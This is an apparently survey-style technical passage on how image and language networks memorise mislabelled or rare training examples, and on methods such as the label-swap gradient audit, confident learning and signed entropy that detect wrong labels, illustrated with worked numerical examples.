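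The group of neurons for the rule added more accurately than the whole network, especially with few wrong answers, but frequency filtering improved accuracy much more. Filtering this group made it more accurate, but still less accurate than the filtered whole network, so the neurons outside the group must have carried useful parts of the rule.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each carry one unit of the rule and one unit of memorised answers. Keeping only 300 neurons leaves 300 units of each, so the two are as mixed as before. Removing the memorised part from every neuron leaves 1,000 units of the rule and no memorised answers. The mix varies between real neurons, which would explain why selecting the best ones helped somewhat.

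Liu and Lu conclude that the rule and the memorised answers are entangled across the same neurons. Their evidence supports this but doesn't prove it, because the method tests only the sets formed by cutting one ranking of the neurons in two. For 1,000 neurons, it tests about 1,000 of the roughly 10³⁰¹ sets that could hold the rule, and one of the others might separate the two better. *Reason to Rote* found a similar result in other networks, where the circuits for memorised and correct answers overlapped heavily.

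### Correct labels that few neurons support

A network may have to memorise unusual examples as well as mislabelled ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. A network can classify most of the pictures correctly from the background, but this fails for the minority with the opposite combination. All the labels are correct, so memorisation here means classifying these minority training pictures correctly without doing equally well on new pictures of the same kind.

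You et al. trained a ResNet-50 and found the channels with the largest gradients for each group of pictures. Setting one to three of these channels to zero changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points for the two majority groups, but by up to 11.96 for the minority groups. The most important channels were spread over several early layers. You et al. take these results as evidence that a few critical neurons memorise the minority pictures.

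The fragility objection applies here too. Before the removals, the network classified more than 97% of the majority training pictures correctly, compared with 69.6% of the water birds on land and 47.8% of the land birds on water, which is slightly below chance with two possible answers. Many minority pictures were probably close to the boundary between the two answers, where a small disturbance can change the prediction. However, fragility doesn't easily explain why accuracy on new minority pictures stayed relatively stable after the removals, since general damage should have affected those as well.

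You and colleagues then trained the network further alongside a copy without its 0.01% most important neurons, rewarding the two for producing similar activations. This raised test accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group by 16.87 percentage points. They think the improvement supports the idea that the critical neurons play a harmful role. But they note that the method implicitly gives more weight to difficult pictures, which could by itself improve accuracy on the minority groups.

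### Sets of neurons and directions across neurons

A subnetwork is often a set of neurons or individual weights that one can keep while deleting the rest. Frequency filtering instead separates out a pattern spread across the weights of every neuron.

An experiment that only removes neurons can miss a separation between a rule and a memorised label. Suppose two neurons have output weights of 3 and 1, and the network stores the rule along the direction (1, 1) and the memorised label along (1, −1). Since (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), the rule has a strength of 2 and the memorised label a strength of 1. Deleting the second neuron leaves (3, 0), which weakens the rule to 1.5 and strengthens the memorised label to 1.5. Deleting the first neuron leaves (0, 1), which weakens the rule to 0.5. But deleting the direction (1, −1) leaves (2, 2), which removes the memorised label without changing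 the rule.

Merullo and colleagues looked for such directions in an image transformer with 86 million weights, which they had trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. They ranked directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, averaged over pictures. Like the Fisher information that Bernstein and colleagues used, this ranking places directions that many pictures share above those that store a single picture's label, even if the loss for that picture curves sharply along them. Merullo and colleagues deleted low-ranking directions from the fully connected layers in the first and last of the transformer's 12 blocks. For comparison, they also trimmed the same layers with a simpler method that needs no data and keeps the directions along which the weights are largest.

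| | Before | After deleting directions with low curvature | After deleting directions with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pictures, assigned label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled pictures, true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| New pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

After the edit, the network assigned most of the mislabelled pictures to their true class. Experiments that removed neurons one by one had not shown whether the changed predictions would be correct. Here the network evidently lost the memorised wrong labels but kept the general rule it had learned. The simpler method removed just as many wrong labels, so finding them didn't require a precise search. The wrong labels seem to be stored in weak directions of the weights, and almost any method that removes those directions may erase them. Editing the earliest and latest layers worked best, which suggests that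 memorisation is neither confined to the late layers nor spread evenly through the network.

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether memorised examples depend on the same directions in a network's weights. They deleted the directions that most affected the network's output for one training picture. Mislabelled pictures lost their assigned label more readily than correctly labelled ones did, and they moved to their true class more often than they kept the wrong label. But after nine such directions were deleted for one mislabelled picture, the network still produced 99.8% of all the wrong labels. The wrong labels therefore didn't depend on a common store that could be destroyed by deleting one picture's directions.

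The result was different for 500 images of pure random noise that Bernstein and colleagues had added to CIFAR-10 in another experiment, each with a random label. Deleting nine directions for one of these images reduced accuracy on all 500 from 100% to 75.6%. In the first layer, real photographs mainly accounted for the directions with the strongest average effect on the output, and the noise images for the weakest. Mislabelled photographs did not differ from correctly labelled ones in this way. They contributed in the same proportion to strong and weak directions, presumably because a frog labelled "ship" still has the edges, colours and textures of a frog. Finding a separate store for unusual inputs therefore does not show that the network has one for unusual labels.

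The separation also depended on the layer. Keeping only the 45 strongest directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the two kinds of image. Bernstein and colleagues describe memorisation as "both diffuse and localizable" because many layers contribute to it, but editing one layer can remove much of it.

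Merullo and colleagues also compared directions with a conventional subnetwork, in a language model with seven billion weights. Memorisation here means reproducing passages from the training text. The subnetwork method, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model stops reproducing a given list of passages. Before editing, the model reproduced nearly all the test passages exactly. After BalancedSubnet, it still reproduced 6.0% of passages from its training text and 60.0% of a separate set of historical quotations. Deleting low-curvature directions instead left 3.4% and 16.1%. The weights BalancedSubnet selected were evidently more specific to the kind of passage on its list than the directions were.

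Deleting those directions also affected abilities other than recitation. The model kept only 66–74% of its original score on mathematics tests and 74–86% on recalling facts, but 95–106% on logical reasoning. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Low curvature seems to mark anything that few training examples use, including precise arithmetic, so a subnetwork found this way is not used only for memorisation.

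Kubo and colleagues claim that a small subnetwork learns the general patterns while the rest of the network fits the wrong labels. How to test this depends on whether they mean a set of neurons or a set of directions. If they mean neurons, keeping only those neurons should preserve accuracy on new pictures and stop the network from reproducing the wrong labels. If they mean directions, that test could fail even though the claim is true, and one would have to delete directions from the weights instead. Both tests are possible on MLP7, and the first could reasonably start with neuron 1462, because it barely responds to the assigned labels.

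## Picking out individual mislabelled examples from internal signals

Someone cleaning a real dataset doesn't know which examples are mislabelled, so they need a score that ranks examples by how likely their labels are to be wrong. Several simple scores do this very well early in training, but much worse once the network has memorised the wrong labels. A method from November 2026 still works at that stage, at least on images, by using gradients instead of activations alone.

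### Scores that fade with memorisation

The simplest score for finding mislabelled examples is the loss. Early in training, the loss might be 4.6 for a picture of a frog labelled "cat" and 0.11 for a correctly labelled frog. After the network memorises the labels, those losses might fall to 0.002 and 0.001. The mislabelled picture's gradient also shrinks, because the predicted probabilities approach the assigned label.

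Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured the decline on CIFAR-10N, the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. They trained ViT-S, a small image transformer pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs on the noisiest set of labels. By the end, the model reproduced 99% of the wrong labels. The table shows how many of 5,000 training pictures each of four simple rules flagged as mislabelled. The true share was 39.4%.

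| A picture is flagged if | After epoch 2 | After epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|
| the network's prediction differs from its label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| its penultimate activation is closer to another class's average than to its own label's | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| most of its ten nearest neighbours have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| it fails the label-swap test described below | 38.8% | 28.9% |

The second rule uses the feature margin, which is the activation's cosine similarity to the average activation for its assigned class minus its highest similarity to any other class average. After epoch 40, this margin was negative for only 7% of the mislabelled pictures. Mislabelled pictures still tended to have smaller margins than correctly labelled ones, so ranking pictures by margin worked better than the rule, with an AUC of 0.843. But choosing a cutoff in that ranking requires true labels.

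Memorisation also made it hard to recover the true class from the penultimate layer. Across the experiments with known true classes, the nearest class other than the assigned one was the true class for at most 8% of mislabelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, this share was always below the 11% expected by chance. Results were similar for the ResNets in which P, the nearest-neighbour measure, fell to zero.

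### Looking back or training again

If records of the training run survive, one can look for mislabelled examples using the network's outputs from before it memorised the labels. Area under the margin, a method from 2020, averages the margin across epochs, where the margin is the assigned label's output score minus the highest other score. Suppose the margin is −4, −3, −1, 1 and 2 over five epochs for a frog labelled "cat", and 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 for a correctly labelled frog. Both pictures end with a positive margin, but their averages are −1 and 4.4. Dataset cartography, also from 2020, records the average and the variation of the assigned label's probability over training. Examples for which this probability stays low are often mislabelled.

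TracIn computes an example's self-influence at saved checkpoints of the network and adds up the values. Self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient, which is roughly proportional to how much one training step on the example would reduce its own loss. An image of a frog labelled "cat" has a large total because its gradient was large for many epochs, even if it is tiny by the end of training.

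Confident learning avoids memorisation by scoring each picture with a network that never trained on it. Li and colleagues split the training set into four parts and trained four more networks, each on three of the parts, then used each network to make predictions for the part it had not trained on. This takes extra computation and requires knowing how to repeat the training.

### The label-swap audit

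Li and colleagues propose an audit that requires only the trained network and its labelled training examples. It measures how each example's gradient is distributed over the weights, regardless of the gradient's size.

For a picture i with label y, let g(y) be the gradient of the loss with respect to a chosen set of weights. In ViT-S these are about 2.95 million weights in the last four blocks, not including the output layer. The gradient allocation is the list of absolute values divided by their sum:

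q(y) = |g(y)| / ‖g(y)‖₁.

If one weight has a gradient of −6 and another has 2, the allocation is (0.75, 0.25). The audit averages the allocations of all pictures with the assigned label c to get a class average μ_c. The allocation margin is then

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − the largest cos(q(y), μ_c) among the other classes c.

When y is the picture's assigned label, the calculation leaves the picture out of that class's average. The audit then finds the other class, a, whose average is most similar to the picture's allocation, and recomputes the gradient as if a were the label. It flags the picture and suggests a as the correct label if m(a) > m(y), a rule with no threshold to tune.

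Each weight's gradient is built from products of an input activation and an error signal backpropagated from the output. The activations depend on the image, and the error signal depends largely on the label. The gradient for a frog image labelled "cat" therefore combines frog activations with the error signal of a cat label, so it matches neither class's gradients well. If the image is relabelled "frog", both parts match the frog class.

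A toy network with four weights and three classes is enough to follow the calculation for such a frog. All the numbers are invented.

| Allocation | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the label "frog" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average for the label "cat" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average for the label "ship" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The frog with its assigned label, "cat" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
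| The same frog relabelled "frog" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

1. With the label "cat", the frog's allocation has a cosine similarity of 0.667 to the cat average, 0.974 to the frog average and 0.548 to the ship average. Its margin is 0.667 − 0.974 = −0.307.
2. The most similar other class is frog, so the audit recomputes the gradient with the label "frog".
3. The new allocation has a similarity of 0.993 to the frog average and 0.575 to the cat average, the next highest. The margin is 0.418.
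4. Since 0.418 is greater than −0.307, the audit flags the picture and suggests "frog".

A correctly labelled frog with the same two allocations would start with a margin of 0.418, which would drop to −0.307 if its label were changed to "cat", so the audit would not flag it.

### What the normalisation cancels

Li and colleagues prove in one line that the network's confidence in a label drops out of the allocation. Let f_c be the output score for class c and p_c its probability. The gradient of the loss is

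∇ℓ(y) = Σ_c (p_c − 1[c = y])∇f_c = −(1 − p_y)(∇f_y − Σ_{c≠y} r_c∇f_c), where r_c = p_c/(1 − p_y).

Here 1[c = y] is 1 for the assigned label and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − p_y multiplies every weight's gradient equally, so dividing by the sum of the absolute gradients removes it. Suppose the bracket for the frog labelled "cat" is (4, −3, 2, −1). The absolute gradients add up to 9.5 when p for cat is 0.05 and to 0.01 when it is 0.999, but the allocation is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) both times. The loss, gradient norm and self-influence all depend on 1 − p_y, which goes to zero as the network fits the label.

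The proof doesn't guarantee that the allocation still reveals the wrong label, because training also changes the expression inside the bracket. The same cancellation works in the output layer, yet the average AUC from auditing that layer alone fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. On the noisiest human labels, auditing the last block gave an AUC of 0.919, the last four blocks 0.965 and all twelve 0.966. Li and colleagues explain that fitting the wrong labels changes the final activations more than those of earlier blocks. Stephenson and colleagues similarly found that mislabelled pictures regrouped mostly in the late layers.

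Without the division by the total, the AUC fell to 0.784. A cosine already ignores the length of a single picture's gradient, so the division presumably helps by keeping a few pictures with large gradients from dominating the class averages. In a separate test, keeping the signs of the gradients lowered the AUC to 0.765. Maini and colleagues' opposed gradients suggest that frogs labelled "cat" push many of the same weights as correctly labelled frogs but in the opposite direction, and taking absolute values makes the two look alike.

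The second gradient calculation improves the ranking only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.965, but it helps more with flagging wrong labels. The label-swap rule found 72% of them, compared with 64% when every picture with a negative margin was flagged.

### Results after the labels are memorised

Li and colleagues tested the audit in 22 image settings, which paired each of 11 sets of noisy labels with two pretrained networks, and in nine text settings with three language models. They trained five times in each setting. The image labels included symmetric noise, human errors and labels taken from web searches. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, after the networks had fitted 99–100% of the wrong ones, the allocation margin kept an AUC of 0.94–0.96, while the AUCs of loss, gradient norm and self-influence fell to 0.73–0.76.

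The table shows the average AUC at the end of training. The last column comes from a separate test on CIFAR-100 with ViT-S, in which 40% of the labels were changed to a similar class, such as from one kind of tree to another.

| Score | 22 image settings | 9 text settings | Labels moved to similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.935 |
| Feature margin | 0.888 | 0.578 | 0.796 |
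| Loss | 0.838 | 0.564 | 0.590 |
| Gradient norm | 0.830 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
| Self-influence | 0.827 | 0.556 | 0.584 |
| TracIn, which needs checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 | 0.709 |

Among scores that use only the final network, the audit was best in all 31 image and text settings. Maini and colleagues also used only the final network, counting how many neurons they had to remove before a prediction changed, and this score had an AUC of 0.89 in their own experiment. TracIn did about as well as the audit on average, and confident learning scored slightly higher than the audit in the 11 ViT-S settings (0.969 against 0.958). Neither difference was statistically significant. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, and confident learning took about 23 minutes.

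Confident learning scored only 0.691 in the test with similar classes. It checks each picture's label using a network that was not trained on that picture, so the network cannot have memorised the label. But when 40% of the pictures of one tree carry the name of another, the network can learn this error from the other pictures and predict the wrong name for the one left out.

Removing the flagged images and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 image settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. For ViT-S on the noisiest human labels, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 89.1%. Removing the same number of images at random gave 73.0%, so the gain depended on which images were removed.

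The audit may be unnecessary if an early checkpoint is available. Li and colleagues report both the plain loss at epoch 2 and the audit of the final network for eight settings, and the loss had the higher AUC in seven of them. These networks were pretrained, so they could already distinguish classes such as frogs and cats after two epochs. The early checkpoint loses its advantage when the classes are harder to learn. On 1,000 species of plants and animals, with 40% of labels moved to a related species, the audit's AUC rose from 0.756 after epoch 2 to 0.852 by epoch 40.

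All the tested networks were pretrained, unlike most networks used to study separation. If a network starts from random weights and learns to recognise frogs at the same time as it learns the wrong labels, its gradients might contain less information about the true class.

The audit also can't show whether the activations of correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures separate, because gradients depend on the assigned label and can differ even when activations are identical. But a high AUC shows that a network that has memorised a wrong label can still contain enough information to identify the label as wrong.

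### From flags to a noise rate

Someone deciding whether to accept a batch of labels may care more about how many are wrong than which ones. The obvious estimate is the share of pictures that the audit flags, which Li and colleagues call the audit's reading. How close the reading is to the true noise rate depends on the audit's recall (the share of mislabelled pictures it flags) and precision (the share of flagged pictures that are mislabelled).

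Take 5,000 pictures, of which 40% are mislabelled, and suppose that recall is 0.70 and precision 0.95. The audit finds 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong labels. These make up 95% of its flags, so it flags about 1,474 pictures in total, or 29%. In general,

reading = noise rate × recall / precision.

The values measured on the noisiest human labels were close to this example: recall was 0.716, precision was 0.973 and the reading was 28.9%. A detector can have an excellent AUC and still estimate the noise rate poorly. The estimate can also be exactly right when the flags are often wrong, if false alarms and missed errors are equal in number.

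Li and colleagues call the audit's estimate of the share of wrong labels a lower bound once the network has fitted its labels. This is true only if recall is below precision, which nobody can check without true labels. Recall was below precision in their main image settings. But on the 1,000-species dataset with 40% symmetric noise, recall was 0.974 and precision 0.916, so the estimate was 42.5%, above the true 40%. On text, the estimate was usually a very loose lower bound, between 1% and 12% when 37–40% of labels were wrong.

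### Why it misses human errors

The audit finds fewer human errors than random ones. About 35% of the wrong human labels for CIFAR-100 name a class from the same broad group as the true one. With ViT-S, the audit found 28% of these and 54% of the other human errors. On the 1,000 species, it likewise found 97% of the wrong labels when they named random species but only 49% when they named related ones.

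Similar classes have similar activations, so their average allocations are probably similar too. In the toy network, if the cat and frog averages were almost the same, the frog would fit both labels about equally well, and swapping the labels would change little.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the audit did much better when the experimenters introduced the errors between similar classes themselves. It found 64% of the errors in the CIFAR-100 test where labels moved to the next class in the same group, but only 28% of human errors within a group. The experimenters chose which pictures to relabel at random, so many of them clearly showed their true class. People presumably make such mistakes mostly on pictures that look like the wrong class, and the activations for those pictures would also point partly towards the wrong label.

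CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 pictures, also supports this. Li and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen person's label per picture, which was wrong for about 5% of them. The audit found 11–18% of the wrong labels among pictures where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class, compared with 39% among pictures that people agreed about.

### A Gaussian cloud for each class

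Activations can still be enough to find wrong labels if the network hasn't fully memorised them. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (ALED) models each class as a Gaussian distribution over the last hidden layer's values before the activation function. It handles two classes at a time.

ALED reduces each picture's values to two dimensions, using the line between the two class averages and a random direction. It then fits a Gaussian to each class with a method that gives outliers little influence, so that a minority of wrong labels won't distort the fit. It averages each picture's probability densities over ten random projections and flags the picture if its average density under the other class is more than twice that under its assigned class.

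In one dimension, suppose the frog cloud is centred at 0 and the cat cloud at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a frog labelled "cat" that lies at 1, the ratio of frog likelihood to cat likelihood is about 55, so ALED flags it. If memorisation moves the frog to 3, the ratio drops to about 0.02 and ALED misses the wrong label.

The researchers tested ALED on four sets of medical images with 5% of the labels wrong. The table gives results for DenseNet121, a pretrained convolutional network.

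| Dataset | ALED: wrong labels found | ALED: precision | Confident learning: wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 84.7% | 84.1% | 42.3% |
| Blood cells | 90.7% | 96.3% | 28.9% |
| Retinal photographs | 46.9% | 32.2% | 14.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 7.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

In a separate experiment on the chest X-rays with 10% label noise, cleaning the data with ALED and retraining reduced test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning. ALED's advantage shrank for networks trained from random weights, whose activations may fit Gaussian distributions less well.

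These results don't conflict with the failure of the feature margin, because the researchers did not test ALED on a network that had memorised all its wrong labels. They trained pretrained networks for at most 16 epochs, and ran ALED on the version of each network with the best validation accuracy.

### Checking whether a network has memorised

The choice of detector therefore depends on how far memorisation has gone, which training accuracy roughly indicates. A network that outputs the assigned label for nearly every training example has also fitted any wrong labels. Lower accuracy is ambiguous, because the network may have missed either correct or wrong labels.

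*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) proposed a measure called susceptibility that needs no true labels. After each epoch, the experimenter gives a small batch of images random labels and trains a copy of the network on them for one step, which leaves the original network unchanged. The drop in the copy's loss shows how easily the network fits arbitrary labels. Susceptibility is the average drop over all epochs so far.

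Forouzesh and colleagues illustrated susceptibility with a deer labelled "cat". An image network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while the same kind of network trained with 50% label noise took two. Across many architectures trained with 50% noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.884 with the share of wrong labels the network had memorised.

They also used susceptibility to choose between networks. Networks with high training accuracy and low susceptibility had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, close to the 77.9% for networks chosen with the help of true labels. But susceptibility describes a whole network, so it can't identify individual mislabelled examples such as the frog.

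### Hard but correct examples

Nearly every detector confuses mislabelled pictures with unusual ones that have correct labels. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, describe this problem for the error L2-norm, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the assigned label. If a correctly labelled frog looks like a cat, the network might predict frog, cat and ship with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which puts the picture 0.93 from its label. An ordinary frog mislabelled "cat", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is also 0.93 from its label, so a detector that removes one picture based on this score will also remove the other.

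*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in prediction entropy during training to separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It equals −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and it is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy usually falls steadily for correctly labelled images and stays high for longer for mislabelled ones. It also stays high for correctly labelled images that are hard to classify, so the method gives entropy a plus sign when the network's prediction matches the assigned label and a minus sign when it doesn't. The signed entropy integral is the sum of these signed values over all epochs.

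Here is an invented example with three epochs.

| Picture | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Signed sum | Unsigned sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy frog labelled "frog" | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Hard frog labelled "frog" | −0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 2.59 |
| Frog labelled "cat" | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.94 | −2.59 | 2.59 |

Entropy alone gives the last two pictures the same score. The sign separates them because the network eventually agrees with the hard frog's label.

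To set a threshold, Li, Zheng and colleagues give some random training pictures a made-up extra label, such as "other conditions". These pictures are certainly mislabelled, and the researchers use their average score as the cut-off for the rest.

The method was tested on medical images using CLIP, a network designed to match pictures with text. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. On images of prostate tissue with half the labels wrong, where the errors followed a reference network's confusions, the method scored 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for area under the margin and 65.9% for entropy without the sign. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, the method scored 81.4% and area under the margin 74.5%.

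The method still had trouble with hard examples. In the prostate test, it wrongly flagged 14% to 26% of correctly labelled images, depending on the class. It also did much worse when errors were rare, with an F1 of 47.8% on skin images when 10% of labels were wrong.

In the prostate test, the signed entropy integral reached an F1 of 75.3% when computed over only the first 50 of 150 epochs. Later windows of the same length scored 50–57%, compared with 50% for flagging half the images at random. Most of its signal therefore comes from what the network predicted before it memorised the wrong labels, much as it does for area under the margin.

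Fang and colleagues combine three signals. The first is the share of a picture's nearest neighbours that have a different assigned label. For a class with 5,000 pictures, they use about 71 neighbours, the square root of the class size. The second is the picture's distance from the centre of the nearest cluster of activations. The third is the L2 norm of its error, averaged over training and compared with that of other pictures with the same label. They then fit two Gaussians to these scores and remove the pictures in the more suspicious-looking one.

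In principle, this helps with the frog that looks like a cat, if its neighbours are still labelled "frog". But the distance to the nearest cluster ignores the assigned label, so it measures how unusual a picture is, which could make the confusion worse. Fang and colleagues report finding at least 98% of wrong labels on 100 ImageNet classes with 40% symmetric noise. That figure doesn't measure how many hard but correctly labelled pictures were wrongly flagged. Symmetric noise is also a mild test, because it is equally likely to mislabel easy and hard pictures.

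Longer training can also reduce false alarms. On CIFAR-100 with all labels correct, the label-swap audit flagged 9.0% of the pictures after two epochs, most of them pictures that ViT-S still got wrong. By epoch 40 the network had learned the hard pictures, and the audit flagged 1.0%. Confident learning flagged 4.6%, because it judges each picture with a network that wasn't trained on it, and such a network is likely to get unusual pictures wrong. But with longer training, the network also fits the confusable errors. With human labels on the same dataset, the audit's estimate of the share of wrong labels fell from 40.3% after epoch 2 to 19.2% after epoch 40. The true share was 41.3%.

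A person may have to check the labels of the hardest pictures, and most of those labels would turn out to be correct. In CIFAR-10H, 62% of the wrong labels were on pictures where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. Because only about 5% of all labels were wrong, roughly three in four of the pictures below that 90% threshold were correctly labelled.
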